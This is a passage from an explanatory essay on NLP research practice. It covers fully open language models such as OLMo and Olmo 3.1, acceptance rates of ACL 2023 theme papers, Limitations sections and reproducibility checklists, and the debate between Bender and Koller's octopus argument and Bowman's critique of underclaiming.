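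How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to what is already available. A person with bad intentions gains little from Olmo 3 if a similarly capable open-weight model can already be downloaded. This argument works for Olmo 3 but would fail for a model more capable than any whose weights are public, so people who disagree about openness in general may agree about a particular release.

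People in this dispute also tend to treat publishing the weights and publishing everything else as one decision. Most misuse requires only the weights. Publishing the training data creates other problems, because text from the web includes personal information and copyrighted work. Ai2 filtered Dolma's content, and OLMo's vocabulary has special tokens to mask personal details, but no filter will catch everything in 4.4 billion documents. The training data and code also make the experiments above possible. So if a developer has already decided to publish the weights of a model like OLMo, fear of misuse is a weak reason to keep the rest secret, and privacy and copyright are better reasons.

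### Fully open models since OLMo

Ai2 has continued the series. In September 2024 it announced OLMoE (Ai2, 2024), a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token and is efficient enough to run on a user's own computer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) followed in January. Olmo 3 came out late that year with 7 or 32 billion weights, and includes "thinking" models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ai2 then trained the larger thinking model for longer and called the result Olmo 3.1.

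Ettinger and colleagues compared it with other open models, including K2-V2 from the LLM360 project, which is also fully open, and Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has only open weights.

| Test | OLMo 2 (32B) | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
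| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| Knowledge across many subjects (MMLU) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |

The improvement over OLMo 2, which wasn't a thinking model, is very large in mathematics and programming, where step-by-step reasoning helps most. But the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.2 to 30.9.

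Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 on seven of the paper's 16 tests and trailed on nine. The difference was less than a point on five of them. Olmo's seven-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to about two questions, because the test has only 30. A newer Qwen model of the same size, which also handles images, beat Olmo on 11 of the 16 tests. However, Olmo was trained on only about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. At the end of 2025, full openness reduced performance only modestly for models of this size.

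The comparison included no closed models. Developers have also released much stronger closed and open-weight models in 2026, so matching Qwen 3 doesn't put a fully open model near the best current systems.

Few groups could repeat the training of Olmo 3 from the beginning. The 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 56 days on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes the extra training for Olmo 3.1 and most of the research behind the final recipe. Ai2 has also released smaller samples of the data, including one of 150 billion tokens for the first stage of training, so that researchers with less money can run their own experiments.

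## How did reviewers and other researchers receive theme papers?

*Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) lists 110 direct submissions to "Reality Check". The chairs accepted 26.36% of these for the main conference and 30.91% for Findings, 63 papers in all. The one theme paper that came through ARR also went to the main conference.

The bottom row of the same table makes the theme look more successful than it was. It gives rates of 20.73% and 18.36% for all 4,559 direct submissions, but the 26 tracks add up to only 3,693 papers. Most of the missing papers probably never reached a decision, because their authors withdrew them or the chairs rejected them without review. In all, 3,847 papers received a full review and a decision. That is 154 more than the tracks contain, and those 154 may have gone through an internal track for conflicts of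 interest. Undecided papers lower the overall rates but apparently not the rates for each track, so it is fairer to compare the theme with the sum of the tracks.

| Direct submissions to ACL 2023 | Papers | Main conference | Findings | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reality Check" | 110 | 26.4% | 30.9% | 57.3% |
| All 26 tracks added together | 3,693 | 23.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Total row in the chairs' table | 4,559 | 20.7% | 18.4% | 39.1% |

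The theme track's advantage in main conference acceptances was about three papers, which could easily be chance. The track did clearly better in Findings. Counting both, only the speech and multimodality track had a higher acceptance rate. The theme track's lead over the other 25 tracks was 12 percentage points, about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

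Authors also stated what type of contribution they were making. Across the whole conference, the chairs accepted 66.25% of reproduction studies, which repeat earlier work to check the results, compared with an average of 46.92%. They accepted 53.54% of position papers and 44.44% of surveys. The rate for engineering experiments, the most common type, was almost exactly average. There were only about 100 position papers, so their higher rate may be due to chance.

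None of this shows that the theme caused the difference. Authors chose their own track, and those who chose the theme may have written better papers. The theme also had its own senior area chairs, whose recommendations predicted final decisions better than reviewers' scores did. The effort to find suitable reviewers also helped position papers in ordinary tracks, since about 85% of all reviews came from someone who had volunteered for that type of contribution. Still, the figures are evidence against the fear that NLP reviewers won't accept a paper that questions the field or offers no new system.

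### The Limitations section

The chairs partly addressed selective reporting by requiring a "Limitations" section, as EMNLP 2022 had. In the ACL call, they said that the section wouldn't count toward the page limit and that they would reject, without review, any paper that lacked it. They wanted the section to be substantive. For example, an author who had tested a method only on English was supposed to say that it works mostly for languages with few word endings.

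Under such a rule, reviewers could hold honest authors' admissions against them. The chairs therefore told reviewers in the ACL review policy not to penalize authors for thinking seriously about the limits of their work.

The chairs accepted 47.62% of papers whose authors said they had discussed limitations and 17.05% of the others, and they recommended keeping the requirement partly for this reason. But the percentages imply that only about 2% of authors gave any answer other than "yes". The chairs found a similar gap on a question meant to catch people who weren't reading, which asked whether the abstract accurately summarized the paper. They accepted 22.09% of papers whose authors didn't answer "yes" to it. Carelessness probably explains both gaps better than candor about limitations does.

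Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied the Limitations sections of 16,067 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025. Before the section became mandatory, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share jumped to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022. At ACL 2023, 22 accepted papers still had no separate section, although omitting it was supposed to mean automatic rejection. The share reached 100% at EMNLP 2025.

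The researchers had a language model label each statement in the limitations sections by type, while people decided which new types to add. On a test sample, agreement among annotators was about the same with the model included as with humans alone. The average number of different limitations per section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025, but the sections stayed short, with a median of about 140 to 150 words since the requirement began.

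The kind of limitation changed as well. In 2020, about 30% of the sections mentioned the limited scope of the study, such as the languages or models it covered. By 2025, more than 65% did. Sections mentioned weaknesses in the method itself less often after 2021. Authors may now be choosing the least damaging limitation to admit, since every study has a limited scope. Another possible cause is the arrival of large language models in the same period, because few groups can afford to test the biggest ones. The early sections also came from the small minority of authors who wrote one voluntarily. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against attributing the change to the requirement.

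They also looked for ways authors soften an admission. When authors followed a limitation with another kind of statement, 40.2% of those statements were about future work, compared with 32.8% when the researchers shuffled the order at random. Authors also put claims of strong results just before a limitation more often than chance would predict. In 2025, 90 papers had a Limitations section that contained no limitations. Some of these sections only listed further languages or models as future work, so readers had to infer that the authors hadn't tested them.

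Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *BAGELS*, writing that authors often underreport limitations and hedge to satisfy editors. Measuring how much authors leave out would require comparing their limitations sections with the faults independent readers find in the same papers, not just analyzing what they disclose.

### What authors tick on a checklist

Checklists are a more detailed attempt to improve reporting. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), a theme paper at ACL 2023, analyzed 10,405 responses to a checklist that authors had to complete at four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" when asked whether their paper gave details such as the number of parameters in each model, the computers used and how they chose their settings. They didn't have to add missing information to the paper.

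Reporting seemed to have improved. For eight of ten items, the "yes" rate was higher than researchers had found by hand-checking 50 papers from EMNLP 2018. This comparison is biased toward the checklist, because the checklist answers are authors' own claims, while the 2018 rates came from an outside check. At NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. The answers hardly changed across the four NLP conferences, so any improvement probably came early and then stalled.

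Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist had higher acceptance rates, except that those with "yes" for every item did worse than the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some authors had ticked every box to get through the form. Reviewers seem to have judged the papers themselves rather than relying on the checklist answers.

About 46% of authors said they had linked to their code. Reviewers rated these papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, than papers without a link, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate. Papers with newly collected data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than other papers, even though most of their authors said they had described the collection. Data may be harder to reproduce, or reviewers may value it less than new models. The checklist had only one item on how authors collected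 data, which is too little to distinguish these explanations.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed checklists so that readers could hold authors to their answers. ACL 2023 did this by attaching the newer Responsible NLP checklist, which also covers ethics, to every published paper. The chairs added a question about AI writing assistants, and 7.3% of authors said they had used one. Among the reviewers, 67% called the checklist somewhat useful and 18% called it very useful.

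EMNLP 2025 also published its checklists, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined all 3,214. Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why. In the main conference, 45% of these explanations were blank or at most ten words long. Length is a crude test, since ten words can be enough to say that a study released no data, but 213 of the 2,074 explanations were blank.

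Some checklists also contained contradictory answers. The form has general questions, such as whether the authors used or created any datasets or software, with follow-up questions about the details. In 281 of the 1,809 main conference checklists (15.5%), the authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to one of its follow-ups. The study's abstract gives a lower figure, 6%. The web form could prevent these contradictions by switching off the follow-up questions after a "no".

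The result on risks is more worrying but also harder to interpret. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, but they counted only 223 "no" answers, with or without an explanation, so most of these authors apparently chose "not applicable". That answer may be reasonable in a paper on grammar but evasive in one on a system that screens job applicants. Publishing the checklists hasn't been enough to make every author careful. It is unknown whether it helped at all, because there is no comparable set of private checklists from the same year.

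### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

The most debated theme paper came from the first theme track. ACL (2020) gave its award for best theme paper to *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) objected to claims that language models "understand" text. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds. Meaning, in their sense, connects form to something outside language, including what a speaker intends to communicate. They reasoned that a model that learns by predicting words has only form to learn from, so more text would not teach it meaning.

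Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

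The octopus does well at small talk because A's messages resemble earlier ones. When A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply with something like "great idea" without being found out. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and has no similar exchange to imitate, so it can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that it had never understood the earlier messages either, and that A had supplied the meaning by assuming that a person was replying.

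Khalifa, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Ten emerging topics at ACL 2020*, noticed that several authors had stepped back to examine the state of the field, and named this paper as one of two award-winning examples. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018, and describes lively discussion of the paper during the conference. In March 2026, Paper Digest's *Most Influential ACL 2020 Paper* (2026) ranked the paper sixth among ACL 2020 papers, but gave no citation count.

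One reply is that text contains more clues about the world than the octopus story suggests. People write down facts, and programmers write tests that state what code should produce. In 2021, Merrill and colleagues proved that such statements can be enough to recover the relations between meanings if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. If an expression's value depends on its context, as with "she" or "here", this can be impossible for any computer program. The result supports a weaker version of Bender and Koller's claim, but it concerns idealized languages and complete recovery of meaning. A system could understand a great deal without recovering meaning completely.

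Other critics reject the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "aunt" means largely consists in knowing how it relates to "sister", "parent" and "child". A model could learn many such relations from text, but finding out whether it has requires examining its internal states, since its training data can't settle the question. Mandelkern and Linzen instead argued in 2024 that a model's words may refer to things. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people have used the word for those trees. A model's words come from the same community of speakers, so they may refer to elms too.

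Bender and Koller's conclusion still holds under their own definition, but these replies give good reasons to doubt that the definition covers everything people mean by "understanding". The octopus thought experiment has been a poor guide to how models behave. Current chat assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and about many situations that nobody has described before. This doesn't refute the principle, because developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, but it does mean that no one can infer what a model will fail to do from the claim that it lacks meaning.

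### The case against overstating failure

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had made much the same point about how other researchers used the octopus paper. He accepted its central claim under some definitions of meaning. But under those definitions, a translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone and still count as having no access to meaning, so the claim can't be used to predict how well the system translates. Bowman found papers that cited the octopus paper as if it had shown specific faults in existing models' performance.

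This was one of several habits that he called "underclaiming", or making the best systems look less capable than they are. The clearest case involved a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, which added misleading sentences to passages from the SQuAD reading test. The best system they examined fell from 81 to 39 on the harder version of their test. A newer model scored 69 on that version by 2019, but researchers kept citing the original result as evidence about current systems. Linzen did so in a paper that received the honorable mention for the 2020 theme.

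Bowman also randomly sampled ten NAACL 2021 papers that analyzed pretrained models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Testing a newer model can reverse a conclusion. On a common-sense reasoning task in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa got 96% right. Readers who find new models' successes reported alongside old models' failures might wrongly conclude that the successes were illusory.

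Another habit was to quote scores from tests made up of questions that a particular model had answered incorrectly. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will also do badly. The same procedure could produce a test on which a careful person would score zero, because people disagree about many language questions. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but their scores don't measure overall ability.

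Bowman thought underclaiming did serious harm in two ways. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers also need to know what systems can do to prepare for more capable ones, including the possibility of catastrophic accidents or misuse. He acknowledged that hype was real and harmful. He recommended that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model had failed, whether much better ones existed, and whether the test was designed to trick the model.

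The best answer to Bowman is that an old failure can still be evidence about a test, even when it is no longer evidence about the best model. Jia and Liang showed that a system could score 81 on SQuAD without reading reliably, so a high SQuAD score alone could not establish that a later system read reliably. Bowman's own figures support this. The 2019 model scored 89 on the ordinary questions, but the misleading sentences still lowered its score by 20 points. He had no results for the best models of 2021, so neither side could say whether the problem had gone away. Until there were such results, it was reasonable to expect the people selling or deploying a system to show that it no longer had the problem.

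This answer justifies citing old failures as a reason to test new models, but not presenting them as facts about those models, which was Bowman's main complaint. The "Reality Check" papers that tested ChatGPT are the most open to that complaint. They named the system they used, as Bowman asked, but anyone who now cites their scores as the limits of chatbots in general would repeat the mistake he described.
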